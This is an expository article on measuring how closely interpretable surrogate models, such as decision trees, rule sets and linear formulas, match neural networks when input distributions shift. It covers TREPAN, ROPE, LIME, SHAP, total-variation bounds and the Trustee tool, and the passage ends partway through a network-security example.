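# Measuring how faithfully a surrogate model matches a neural network when the inputs change

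## What fidelity measures and why it depends on the inputs

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a linear formula, that approximates the outputs of a neural network and that people can read in its place. Neural networks often predict better than simple models, but a person can check almost nothing by looking at their learned weights. In a decision tree with a dozen branches, a doctor can see which symptoms lead to a verdict of "high risk", and an engineer can find the sensor reading at which a controller changes its output. Their conclusions apply to the network only to the extent that the two models give the same outputs. Fidelity measures how closely those outputs match.

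Researchers usually measure fidelity on a held-out test set, which is data they don't use for fitting but draw from the same probability distribution as the rest, called the training distribution. Once in use, the network may receive inputs from a different distribution, called a shifted distribution, such as patients at a second hospital or next year's internet traffic. Fidelity can be far lower on these inputs than on the test set, partly because of how people build surrogates and partly because of what the measure averages over.

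### Extraction by querying

To extract a surrogate, a researcher runs the network on a set of inputs and fits a simple model to the resulting input-output pairs. The researcher doesn't use the true answers. The inputs can be real or generated, since the network returns an output for any input of the right format.

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained network. TREPAN first replaces the label of every training example with the network's classification, then grows the tree node by node. An ordinary tree learner has few examples left at the lower branches because each split divides the data, so TREPAN adds generated inputs. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's own distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the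 path to the node, and labels the resulting input with the network's classification. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 instances before choosing each split. The heart-disease data had only 303 examples, so most of the instances considered for that dataset were generated.

At each step, TREPAN expands the node that accounts for the most disagreement between the tree and the network, calculated as the estimated share of inputs that reach the node times the share of those inputs on which the two disagree. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 internal nodes to keep them readable. On four tasks, the trees gave the same answer as the network on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples.

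About twenty years later, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, took the same approach with a different source of inputs. Their algorithm fits a mixture of Gaussians (a combination of bell-shaped distributions) to the training data, samples new inputs from it that satisfy the conditions at a given node of the tree, and labels them with the model under study. That model was a neural network in some of their tests, but the two tests they examined most closely used a random forest that predicts diabetes risk and a control policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. Bastani, Kim and Bastani prove that with enough samples the extracted tree converges to the one the same procedure would build from unlimited data. This guarantees a match between the two trees on inputs from the fitted mixture, but not a match between the tree and the model.

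### Fidelity, agreement and accuracy

Write f for the network, g for the surrogate and D for a distribution of inputs. The commonest definition of fidelity is then

F(D) = Pr[ f(x) = g(x) ], for x drawn from D.

Fidelity is the share of inputs from a distribution D on which two models, f and g, give the same output. One estimates it by running both models on a sample from D and counting the matches. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues study how attackers copy a model they can only query. Their definition of fidelity includes D, which the attacker chooses to suit a purpose. An attacker looking for inputs that fool the model, for instance, cares about a perturbed distribution rather than the natural one. The choice of D stops mattering only when f and g return identical outputs on every possible input, which Jagielski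 and colleagues call functional equivalence. Fidelity is then 1 on every distribution. In all other cases, a fidelity figure is incomplete without a stated D.

Plain agreement can overstate a surrogate's fidelity when one class is rare. If a network flags 12% of patients as high risk, a surrogate that never flags anyone agrees with it on 88% of them. Bastani and colleagues therefore used the F1 score for two-class tasks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated here by treating the network's outputs as the correct labels. Precision is the share of the surrogate's flags that the network also raises, and recall is the share of the network's flags that the surrogate reproduces. The surrogate that never flags anyone has an F1 score of zero.

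For numerical outputs the usual choice is R-squared against the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines it as

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

A value of 1 means a perfect match, and a surrogate that always returned the network's average output would score 0. The expectation and the variance are both computed over D, so the score can change with the spread of the network's outputs even if the errors stay the same size. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) reports weighted squared and absolute errors alongside R-squared, and computes them over perturbed versions of an input. In *Annexe 3*, the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, recommends R-squared as a metric of how well a surrogate approximates an opaque system, but does not specify the inputs on which to compute it.

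Accuracy, unlike fidelity, measures how often a model's output matches the true answer. Craven and Shavlik's results on promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, show how much the two measures can differ. The network classified 90.6% of test examples correctly and the tree 87.6%, yet they agreed on only 85.7%. Because the task has two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the tree must have been right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of examples. The network erred on 9.4%, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of its mistakes. Someone studying the tree to learn why the network makes mistakes would therefore be using a model that classifies most of those examples correctly. On the voting records of members of Congress, where fidelity was 95.9%, the same calculation shows that the tree reproduced 83% of the network's mistakes.

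A surrogate can also have high fidelity and poor accuracy. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R-squared of 0.92, but the small part it missed included much of what made the network useful. Against the true costs, the surrogate's R-squared was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the data.

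Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should leave out human-provided correct answers, because an explanation has to cover a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. Measuring a diagnostic network's accuracy at a second hospital requires finding out which patients had the disease, whereas measuring a surrogate's fidelity there requires the patients' records and the ability to run the network, because the network's outputs serve as the labels. Fidelity can therefore be measured on any unlabelled data, including inputs for which no true answer exists.

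### How a shift lowers fidelity

Fidelity on a distribution is an average. Divide the possible inputs into regions, and F(D) is the agreement in each region multiplied by that region's share of D, added up. Take two regions:

| | Agreement | Share before the shift | Share after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 0.99 | 95% | 50% |
| Region B | 0.40 | 5% | 50% |
| Fidelity | | 0.96 | 0.695 |

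Before the shift, fidelity is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 0.96. When inputs are split evenly between the two regions, it falls to 0.695, even though both models still give the same output for each input. The surrogate always matched the network poorly in region B, where about three quarters of all disagreements fell even before the shift, but inputs from B were too rare to lower the average much.

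Extraction tends to leave gaps like this. TREPAN, for example, chooses where to grow the tree by multiplying the rate of disagreement by the share of inputs affected. With the figures above, region B has the higher priority, at 0.03 against 0.0095 for A. If B held only 1% of the inputs, its priority would fall to 0.006, against 0.0099 for A, and TREPAN would keep refining A, where the tree already matches the network on 99% of inputs. If the tree's size were capped, TREPAN might never refine B. That is a good use of limited branches as long as B stays rare.

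Shares do move this much in practice. Bastani and colleagues compared the patients of two healthcare providers. At the first, 2% had a diagnosis coded as "mixed hyperlipidemia", a form of high cholesterol, and 1% had a diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose. At the second, the figures were 19% and 10%. Some of the difference arose because doctors recorded the same complaint under different but neighbouring codes. Impaired fasting glucose never appeared in the trees extracted from random forests trained on the first provider's patients. Bastani and colleagues trained a separate forest for the second provider, so they did not measure how fidelity changes from one provider to the other, but the example shows that a difference as ordinary as how doctors code diagnoses can shift the inputs.

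The mix of inputs can also change within a single leaf of the surrogate. *ShapShift* (2026) describes a method for explaining why a model's average prediction differs between two distributions. For models that are not trees, the method fits a surrogate tree and compares the model's mean output in each leaf under both distributions. If the model gave every input in a leaf the same output, those means would not change, and changes in the share of inputs reaching each leaf would explain the whole difference. With trees grown in the usual way, the unexplained part was often too large for the method to be useful. The method therefore grows the tree on data from both distributions, using a splitting rule designed to keep that part small.

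The problem is harder in a region that the training distribution never reaches. Fidelity measured on that distribution gives the region zero weight, so agreement inside it could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing the result. The surrogate still returns an output there, but it was never fitted to match the network on such inputs, so agreement depends on how each model extrapolates. A decision tree that predicts a number gives one constant value for everything beyond its last threshold, while a network made of the common piecewise-linear units may keep rising or falling in a straight line, widening the gap as inputs move further out.

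Generated queries only partly help with this. TREPAN draws each feature's values from that feature's distribution in the training data, and the Gaussian mixture of Bastani and colleagues puts very little probability far from the data it was fitted to. Both methods produce new combinations of familiar values but are unlikely to produce unfamiliar values. For instance, TREPAN will never generate a patient with a diagnosis code that no training patient had, because that code has a frequency of zero in the training data.

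Fidelity can also fall when features become less correlated with each other, even if each feature keeps its old distribution. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a minimal example with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are perfectly correlated in the training data. The true outcome is 1 when x₁ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The surrogate uses this same rule, but the model applies it to x₂ instead of x₁. The two features always have the same sign on the training distribution, so the surrogate and the model agree on every input and fidelity is exactly 1, even though the surrogate depends on a feature that the model ignores.

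If the features instead vary independently, and each is positive as often as negative, their signs match half the time and fidelity drops from 1 to 0.5. If one feature always equaled the negative of the other, fidelity would drop to 0. Fidelity also falls when the features are still correlated, but less strongly. For two normally distributed features with mean zero and correlation ρ, the signs match with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 0.955 at a correlation of 0.99, 0.86 at 0.9 and 0.67 at 0.5.

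The example is troubling because the flaw is in the model rather than the surrogate. The true outcome follows x₁, so after the shift the surrogate is still right every time, while the model is right only half of the time. A person who read the surrogate before the shift would have approved the model, believing it used the correct feature. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that many of the faults people hope to find with explanations are of this sort. They cite a known case where the data linked asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, a pattern that may not hold if the data change. They propose fitting the surrogate against the worst of a set of shifts.

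Querying the model with generated inputs can also expose the mistake. TREPAN draws the features independently, so it would soon produce an input with x₁ positive and x₂ negative, and the model's output for that input would favour a split on x₂. The mixture used by Bastani and colleagues does this less reliably, since its small Gaussians lie along the diagonal and the two features usually have similar values. In either case, the usual test on held-out data from the training distribution would not distinguish the better tree, because a tree that splits on x₁ and a tree that splits on x₂ both score 1.

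Bastani and colleagues found something similar in their cart-pole experiment. Physically, the right action should not depend on the cart's position on its track, but the extracted tree showed a policy that did depend on it. They attribute this to the simulation always starting from a similar position, which made position and velocity highly correlated, so the policy could use either one. They warn that the policy may not generalise to other starting positions. A tree extracted from the same simulated runs could also use either variable.

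There is evidence that language models with matching outputs often depend differently on their inputs. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied how well one language model can stand in for another whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, so their surrogates are not simple models. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded each model's log-odds for the answer. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the original log-odds and 0.45 for the changes. They define every such score relative to a stated collection of texts.

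People who treat fidelity as evidence of how a model works rely on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The two-feature example is a counterexample when predictions are compared on only one distribution. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, and that the degree may vary across the input space.

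### How far fidelity can move

There is a limit to how much a given shift can do, and the proof takes a few lines. Let P be the training distribution, Q the shifted one, and M the set of inputs on which surrogate and network match. Fidelity on P is the probability that P assigns to M, and fidelity on Q is the probability that Q assigns to M. The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set. M is one such set. Therefore

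|F(P) − F(Q)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

In the example with regions A and B, suppose that only each region's share of the inputs changes, while the distribution within each region stays the same. The distance is then 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, so by the bound, fidelity can change by at most 0.45. It changed by 0.27, which is the 0.45 of probability that moved multiplied by the difference in agreement between the regions, 0.99 − 0.40 = 0.59. Fidelity would have changed by the full 0.45 only if the models had agreed everywhere in A and nowhere in B.

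Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a related bound on a classifier's error when it moves from one domain to another. They use a divergence defined as twice the total variation distance, while Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, states a version with the distance itself. The 2010 bound includes an extra term for the possibility that the correct answers differ between the domains. For fidelity this term is zero, because the network's outputs serve as the correct answers and the network is the same in both domains.

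Ben-David and colleagues also give a tighter bound. The total variation distance covers every possible set of inputs, including sets too intricate for any plausible pair of models to disagree on. If both models belong to a restricted class H, only the sets on which some two members of H disagree are needed. The divergence over these sets is called the HΔH-divergence, and half of it bounds the change in disagreement between any two members of H, and so the change in fidelity for two-class outputs. Unlike total variation, it can be estimated from finite unlabelled samples, provided that H has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's complexity. *Domain Adaptation* extends this work with a distance between distributions that suits arbitrary loss functions and hence numerical outputs.

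These bounds are seldom useful in practice, because real inputs have many features and small differences add up. Shifting the mean of one normally distributed feature by a fifth of a standard deviation produces a total variation distance of 0.08. The same shift in 100 independent features produces a distance of 0.68, and in 384, the number in the diabetes data of Bastani and colleagues, it produces 0.95. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.96 on the original inputs would then have a guaranteed fidelity of only 0.01 on the shifted ones. If a classifier can tell which of two equally common populations an input came from nine times out of ten, the distance between them is at least 0.8. A single feature that identifies the source, such as a hospital's own billing code, raises the distance to nearly 1 even if both models ignore that feature.

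The two-feature example shows how much the bound depends on how the inputs are described. If we record only the signs of x₁ and x₂, the distance between the correlated and independent distributions is 0.5, exactly the amount by which fidelity fell. If we record their precise values, the training inputs all lie on a line where inputs from the shifted distribution almost never fall, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any change in fidelity.

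Restricting the class of models, H, does not make the guarantee useful for neural networks, because H has to contain the network as well as the surrogate. The estimate of the divergence includes a correction that grows with the complexity of H. With a VC dimension of 1,000, which is modest for a neural network, and 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the formula of Ben-David and colleagues adds about 0.99 to the bound on the change in fidelity at 95% confidence, although fidelity cannot change by more than 1.

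If the network can still be run, anyone who holds those 100,000 inputs from the shifted distribution can do better by running both models on them and counting the matches. If the inputs are a random sample, the match rate would give the fidelity on that distribution to within about a third of a percentage point.

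## Risk models explained in one place and tested in another

A court or hospital may use a risk model on people from a different place than where its data came from. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured how this affects a surrogate's fidelity. They built surrogates of a five-layer neural network with data from one place. Then, without changing either model, they checked how closely each surrogate matched the network on people from another place.

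The researchers used three US datasets. The bail data cover 31,000 defendants in two states, labeled by whether each committed a new crime while on bail. The school data cover 19,000 students in two districts, labeled by whether they graduated on time. The health data cover 22,000 patients in two California counties, labeled by whether they had a diabetes diagnosis. For each dataset, the researchers picked one place at random, built the surrogates from its data, and tested them on data from the other place.

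They compared their own method, ROPE (Robust Post hoc Explanations), with three earlier methods, MUSE, LIME and SHAP. MUSE produces a two-level rule set. In the bail example from *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), an outer rule picks out a group, such as people charged with a misdemeanour who have more than one prior arrest, and inner rules predict risk within that group. LIME explains a single prediction by generating variations of one person's record, running the model on them and fitting a linear model that gives most weight to the variations closest to the original. SHAP also explains single predictions with a linear model, but sets the weights using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. To turn LIME or SHAP into a surrogate for the whole network, the researchers chose K representative people and used the nearest representative's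 linear model for everyone else.

ROPE can produce one logistic regression (a linear formula whose output is converted into a probability) or one rule set. It can also divide the training data into K clusters and fit a separate model to each. The table gives each surrogate's fidelity at the first location and then at the second.

| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
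| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several logistic regressions | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

MUSE lost between 21% and 23% of its fidelity. In the second school district it agreed with the network on 51% of students, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that MUSE did worst because it uses only the training data, whereas LIME and SHAP also generate inputs. ROPE's several rule sets had the highest fidelity in both places on all three datasets, and in the second place they were 9 to 12 points ahead of the best earlier method. They still disagreed with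 the network on 23% of defendants in the second state.

The results were similar for gradient-boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines. MUSE lost 14% to 25% of its fidelity on these models, while no version of ROPE lost more than 4.3%.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a measure of shift. The first figure in each pair comes from the same data used to build the surrogates, so part of each drop may be ordinary overfitting. A held-out sample from the first state would have separated overfitting from the effect of the shift. Each dataset also has only one pair of places, tested in one direction. The individual fidelity figures are precise because each place has thousands of people, but three moves are little evidence of how fidelity changes between places in general.

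### A small drop from a low start

ROPE's single logistic regression lost 3% of its fidelity on the bail data, while LIME lost 19%. LIME still had higher fidelity in the second state, at 0.64 against 0.59. On the school data, the logistic regression lost no fidelity, the smallest loss in the table, but it disagreed with the network on 43% of students in both districts. It did not beat LIME or SHAP in the second location on any of the three datasets.

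A surrogate that ignores its inputs can have an equally small drop in fidelity. If the network rates 60% of defendants as high risk in one state and 59% in the other, a surrogate that rates everyone as high risk goes from 0.60 to 0.59, almost the same as the logistic regression. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not report the network's mix of answers, so it is hard to tell how much better their 0.61 is than the score of a surrogate that ignores its inputs.

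*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) scores local surrogates separately for fidelity, stability between repeated runs, and regularity, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. A surrogate with the same weights for every input would be perfectly regular even if it matched the model badly.

ROPE does not always start so low. When the model was a support vector machine, the fidelity of ROPE's single logistic regression went from 0.81 to 0.79 on the bail data, while LIME, SHAP and MUSE all started higher and fell to between 0.64 and 0.73. A single linear formula probably fit that model much better than it fit the network.

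### Fitting a surrogate to the worst shift

An ordinary surrogate g minimises its average disagreement with the network f on the training distribution P. Write L(x) for the disagreement on input x, for example 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they match. ROPE considers a set Δ of possible shifts and looks for the surrogate whose average disagreement is lowest under the worst of them:

minimise over g: max over δ in Δ of E[ L(x + δ) ], for x drawn from P.

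Each δ is a list of changes, one per feature, that applies to the whole population. If δ only adds two years to age, everyone in the shifted population is two years older. The objective is called minimax because it minimises a maximum.

The choice of Δ rests on the idea that people reading an explanation want to know what happens when a few features change. Ideally, Δ would contain every shift that changes at most s₀ features, each by at most δ_max. That set is awkward to search because it is not convex: the average of a shift in one feature and a shift in another changes both. ROPE replaces the limit on the number of features with a limit on the total change:

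Σ|δᵢ| ≤ s₀, and |δᵢ| ≤ δ_max for every feature i.

The new set is convex and also allows small changes to many features at once. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that it contains the original set, but this is guaranteed only if δ_max is at most 1, as it would be for yes-or-no features. For example, with s₀ = 2 and δ_max = 3, changing two features by 3 each gives a total of 6, which exceeds the limit of 2.

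Finding the worst shift for a whole population is still hard, so ROPE uses an upper bound:

max over δ of E[ L(x + δ) ] ≤ E[ max over δ of L(x + δ) ].

The left side of the inequality applies one shift to everyone, while the right side gives each person the shift that is worst for them. For any single shift, each person's disagreement is no greater than under their own worst shift, so the average can't be greater either. The gap can be large. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of defendant, and one shift causes disagreement only on the first kind while another causes it only on the second. The left side is then 0.5 and the right side is 1.

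For linear surrogates, ROPE minimises the right-hand side by adversarial training, a technique developed to make classifiers resistant to tampered inputs. At each step it takes one person's record, finds the change from the set Δ that makes the disagreement as large as possible, and adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the disagreement on the changed record. To find the change quickly, it treats the disagreement as a linear function of the features. Under this approximation, the disagreement is largest when the features with the steepest slopes are changed by δ_max each until the total change reaches s₀. These slopes depend on the network as well as the surrogate. The approximation suits a network, but a decision forest's output is flat almost everywhere, with jumps in between, so its slopes carry little information.

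Rule sets have no continuous weights to adjust, so ROPE draws k random changes from Δ and counts a rule as wrong for a person if the network's output differs from the rule's label under any of them. It then searches for a limited number of rules that cover many people and are rarely wrong. To make the search tractable, it checks only whether a rule applies to the original record. For example, a rule for people aged 45 or over is still tested on a 45-year-old whose age has been changed to 44, although the rule would no longer apply. The search has a weak guarantee. Its result is proven to score at least about a quarter of the best possible value, after adding a constant that keeps the score from being negative.

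### The effect of changing one feature

People often read a surrogate to learn how much one feature matters. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that a surrogate with a low worst-case error also gets this approximately right. Suppose the outputs are numbers, L is the absolute difference between them, and the average of each person's worst disagreement is at most ε. Now change feature i by an amount c that Δ allows, and write x′ for the changed record. The surrogate's estimate of the effect differs from the true effect on the network by

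[g(x′) − g(x)] − [f(x′) − f(x)] = [g(x′) − f(x′)] − [g(x) − f(x)].

The right-hand side is the error on the changed record minus the error on the original. The size of each error is at most ε on average, since Δ includes both the change c and no change. The difference between the effects is therefore at most 2ε on average. A surrogate that depends on the wrong one of two correlated features cannot have a small ε, because its output will differ from the network's when only one of those features changes.

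The guarantee is loose at the fidelities in the table. The several rule sets disagreed with the network on 18% of the bail training data, so if the outputs are coded as 0 and 1, ε is at least 0.18 and the bound is at least 0.36. If changing one feature altered the network's answer for 30% of defendants, a surrogate that showed no effect would still satisfy the bound.

### Whether two states differ by a small shift

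The guarantee holds only for shifts in Δ, which add the same amount to everyone's record, and a move from one state to another does not seem to be such a shift. Adding the same amount makes sense for age, but not for a feature that is 1 for people with a prior conviction and 0 for everyone else. Adding 1 would give people with a conviction a value of 2, which has no meaning.

The upper bound that ROPE minimises covers more than these uniform shifts. Since each person can have a different change, it covers any population that could be made by changing each record in the first within the limits of Δ. For example, changing one feature from 0 to 1 for 17% of patients would reproduce the difference in cholesterol diagnoses between the two healthcare providers described earlier, and Δ allows this if s₀ and δ_max are both at least 1. But real populations differ in many features at once. Changes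 within Δ could not produce a group of defendants in the second state with no close counterpart in the first.

The bound's coverage of the second state can be partly checked. If a surrogate's disagreement with the network in that state exceeds ε, calculated exactly in the first, the second state must lie outside what the bound covers. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not report ε, s₀ or δ_max for their real datasets, so ROPE's smaller losses there are evidence that the method works in practice on those three moves, but the theory does not explain them.

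In *Locally Invariant Explanations*, Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2023) raise related objections to ROPE: that it considers only linear shifts, that adversarial training can be slow and sometimes unstable, and that it seems suited mainly to tabular data.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested larger and more varied shifts on synthetic data. They generated 5,000 points with between 2 and 10 normally distributed features, gave each point a random label and trained a five-layer network on the result. They then changed the correlations between features, the means or the variances, and averaged the loss of fidelity over 100 runs:

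- When correlations changed, MUSE lost the most fidelity, with LIME and SHAP close behind. ROPE lost less than 10%.
- When means changed, MUSE lost fidelity even for small changes. LIME and SHAP were closer to ROPE than to MUSE.
- When variances changed, the results resembled those for means.

Only the change in means is a uniform shift of the kind in ROPE's objective, so the other two results suggest that ROPE is robust to somewhat more than its objective covers. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) also finds, for a different kind of explanation, that faithfulness falls as second moments (which reflect means, variances and correlations) change. However, the synthetic networks were trained only on random labels, so they may behave differently from real risk models. The correlation test is also described as drawing one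 correlation between −1 and 1 for all pairs of features, but ten features can't all have correlations below −1/9 with each other, so the description can't be quite complete.

A change in the mix of population groups may affect fidelity more than any small change to individual records. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, compared fidelity between groups within the same dataset. For a network predicting income, LIME's agreement with the network differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women. If agreement within each group stayed the same, raising the lower-fidelity group's share of the population from 50% to 80% would reduce overall fidelity by about 6 points. On law student data, fidelity for surrogates of the whole network was 11.5 to 13.5 points below average for the worst-served racial group.

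Balagopalan and colleagues then refitted LIME with extra weight on the examples it had first got wrong. This narrowed the gaps between groups on three datasets, though some gaps remained. It did not narrow them on the reoffending data, which is the most similar to the bail data. Giving each group equal weight when fitting decision trees did not help on most datasets.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, used simulations to look for causes of the gap in LIME's fidelity between groups. They removed part of the range of one feature from one group's training data and tested on the full population. As the overlap between training and test ranges fell from 100% to 20%, the gap rose from 0.18 to 0.84 points. It reached 4.46 points when the network also had group membership as an input. The two-state test holds the network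 fixed, but Mhasawade and colleagues trained a new one for each condition, so their figures combine changes in the network with changes in how well LIME matches it.

### Whether robustness costs fidelity

Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that ROPE gains robustness without losing fidelity on the original data. They point to the versions of ROPE that use several models, which match or beat the earlier methods both in the place where the explanations were built and in the place where they were tested. The one exception is on the health data, where the version with several logistic regressions scores one point below SHAP.

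The methods in this comparison differ in more than their objectives. ROPE fits each of its K models to a whole cluster of people, while LIME and SHAP fit theirs to explain one person and then apply them to everyone nearby. Within a fixed class of surrogates, the one with the least average disagreement on the training distribution has the highest fidelity there by definition, so a surrogate fitted with a robust objective can at best equal it. ROPE's lead over the other methods on the original data must therefore come from something other than its robust objective, such as the clusters, the form of the models or a better search. To measure how much fidelity the robust objective loses, one would fit the same kind of model to the same clusters with all shifts set to zero. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not report such a test.

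Robustness need not worsen the fit to the training data if several surrogates match the network equally well there and one of them also matches it elsewhere. In general, a simple surrogate has to trade one for the other. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a version of this. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the class can achieve over all possible inputs. Every surrogate then has an error of at least d on some input, so however well it fits in one neighbourhood, it has an error that large in another. If the class contains the network itself, d is zero and a surrogate can match the network everywhere.

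Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and prove this for SmoothGrad, which averages a model's slopes over noisy copies of an input. They study robustness to tampering with individual inputs. Han and colleagues show that SmoothGrad is equivalent to fitting a local linear surrogate, so Tan and Tian's result is relevant here, though it does not establish how much faithfulness ROPE loses.

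Results for LINEX, a rival method from Dhurandhar and colleagues, suggest how the loss of fidelity varies. LINEX fits linear models to two resampled sets of inputs near the case it explains. If the two fits give a feature's weight opposite signs, it tends to set that weight to zero. Otherwise, it tends to keep the smaller weight. On measurements of iris flowers, LINEX's average error against the model was 0.013, slightly lower than LIME's 0.015. On images of clothing, its explanations were more consistent between similar images than those of MeLIME, a variant of LIME that generates realistic inputs, but its average error was 0.100, compared with MeLIME's 0.001.

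### Recovering rules that are already known

As in the example of two correlated features, a surrogate can match a model while using different features. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed how much this can matter by explaining a bail classifier that used race and gender. They altered MUSE to leave out those features and include ones that people consider relevant, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier after seeing one of these explanations than after seeing the classifier itself.

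One can check for this when the model is itself readable. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained logistic regressions and rule sets on data about people from one place, treated them as black boxes, and built surrogates with data from another. On the bail data, the distance between the weights of a logistic regression and those of its surrogate was 2.69 for ROPE's single logistic regression, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. When the black box was a rule set, ROPE's single rule set recovered an average of 6.23 of the black box's rules, and MUSE recovered 4.39.

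When the black box consisted of several models, one for each subgroup, ROPE needed several models too. The distance was 2.93 when ROPE used several logistic regressions and 4.73 when it used only one, barely better than SHAP's 4.96.

The comparison of weights may be unfair to LIME and SHAP. Han and colleagues show that, in their formal version of these methods, the explanation of a linear model on continuous data is each weight multiplied by the person's value for that feature. If the model's weight for age is 0.5, the explanation for a 40-year-old gives 20, which correctly describes how much age contributed to the prediction but is far from 0.5. Some of the distance that Lakkaraju and colleagues measured could therefore be a difference in units, depending on how they ran the two methods. The comparison of rule sets does not have this problem, but 6.23 matches could be most of the black box's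 rules or only a few, and we can't tell which without the total.

A distance of 2.69 is also hard to interpret by itself, because two models can give the same yes-or-no answer for every possible person and still have very different weights. For example, doubling every weight and the constant term in a logistic regression changes its probabilities but none of its answers at the usual threshold of 0.5. Scaling both sets of weights to the same length before comparing them would remove that ambiguity.

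## Network-security classifiers and the decision trees extracted from them

Programs that label network connections as harmless or as a type of attack constantly meet new inputs, because software changes and attackers deliberately vary their methods. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, present Trustee, a tool that extracts a decision tree from such a classifier so that a network operator can check what the classifier relies on before installing it. They also tested several classifiers on altered or newly recorded traffic, and report how the classifiers performed but not how well the trees still matched them. In two cases, the published details are enough to work out much of the answer.

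### How Trustee chooses a tree

Trustee takes the classifier's training data and replaces every label with the classifier's own output. An inner loop then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the data and split it into a fitting part and a test part.
2. Fit a tree to the first part with CART, a standard algorithm that chooses, at each node, the split that best separates the labels.
3. Find the cases in the test part where the tree and the classifier differ.
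4. Add those cases to the data again, so that later samples contain them more often.

Jacobs and colleagues suggest 50 rounds, each using a sample of 30% of the data. Trustee keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, measured by F1 for classification and R-squared for regression. It then ranks the tree's branches by how many inputs they classify and keeps only the top k, with a suggested k of 10. Trustee repeats this whole process, with 10 repetitions suggested, and returns the pruned tree that agrees most with the others.

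The cases that Trustee adds back are copies of inputs it already had, whereas TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues generate new inputs. Trustee's tree is therefore fitted only to the classifier's outputs on traffic from one dataset. Pruning limits the tree further by removing branches that few of those inputs reach. Jacobs and colleagues argue that such branches often reflect overfitting and can be ignored when explaining a classifier's main decisions. But many inputs may reach those same branches in traffic from another network.

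The outer loop protects against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times without it on one task, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others on only about 80% of inputs. Two trees that each match the classifier on 99% of inputs must agree with each other on at least 98%, since they can differ only where at least one of them differs from the classifier. But trees can agree with each other without matching the classifier. Ten trees fitted to samples of the same traffic may all split on the same feature. If new traffic breaks the link between that feature and the classifier's output, all ten will still agree with each other, but none will match the classifier.

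For each of the seven models they studied, including one that controls video streaming, Jacobs and colleagues report a fidelity of at least 0.99.

### Three bytes that reproduce a network

One of these models is a convolutional network that distinguishes traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic. It reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. The tree that Trustee extracted from it has three decision nodes, which read bytes 43, 47 and 49. The tree gave the same classification as the network on every test session.

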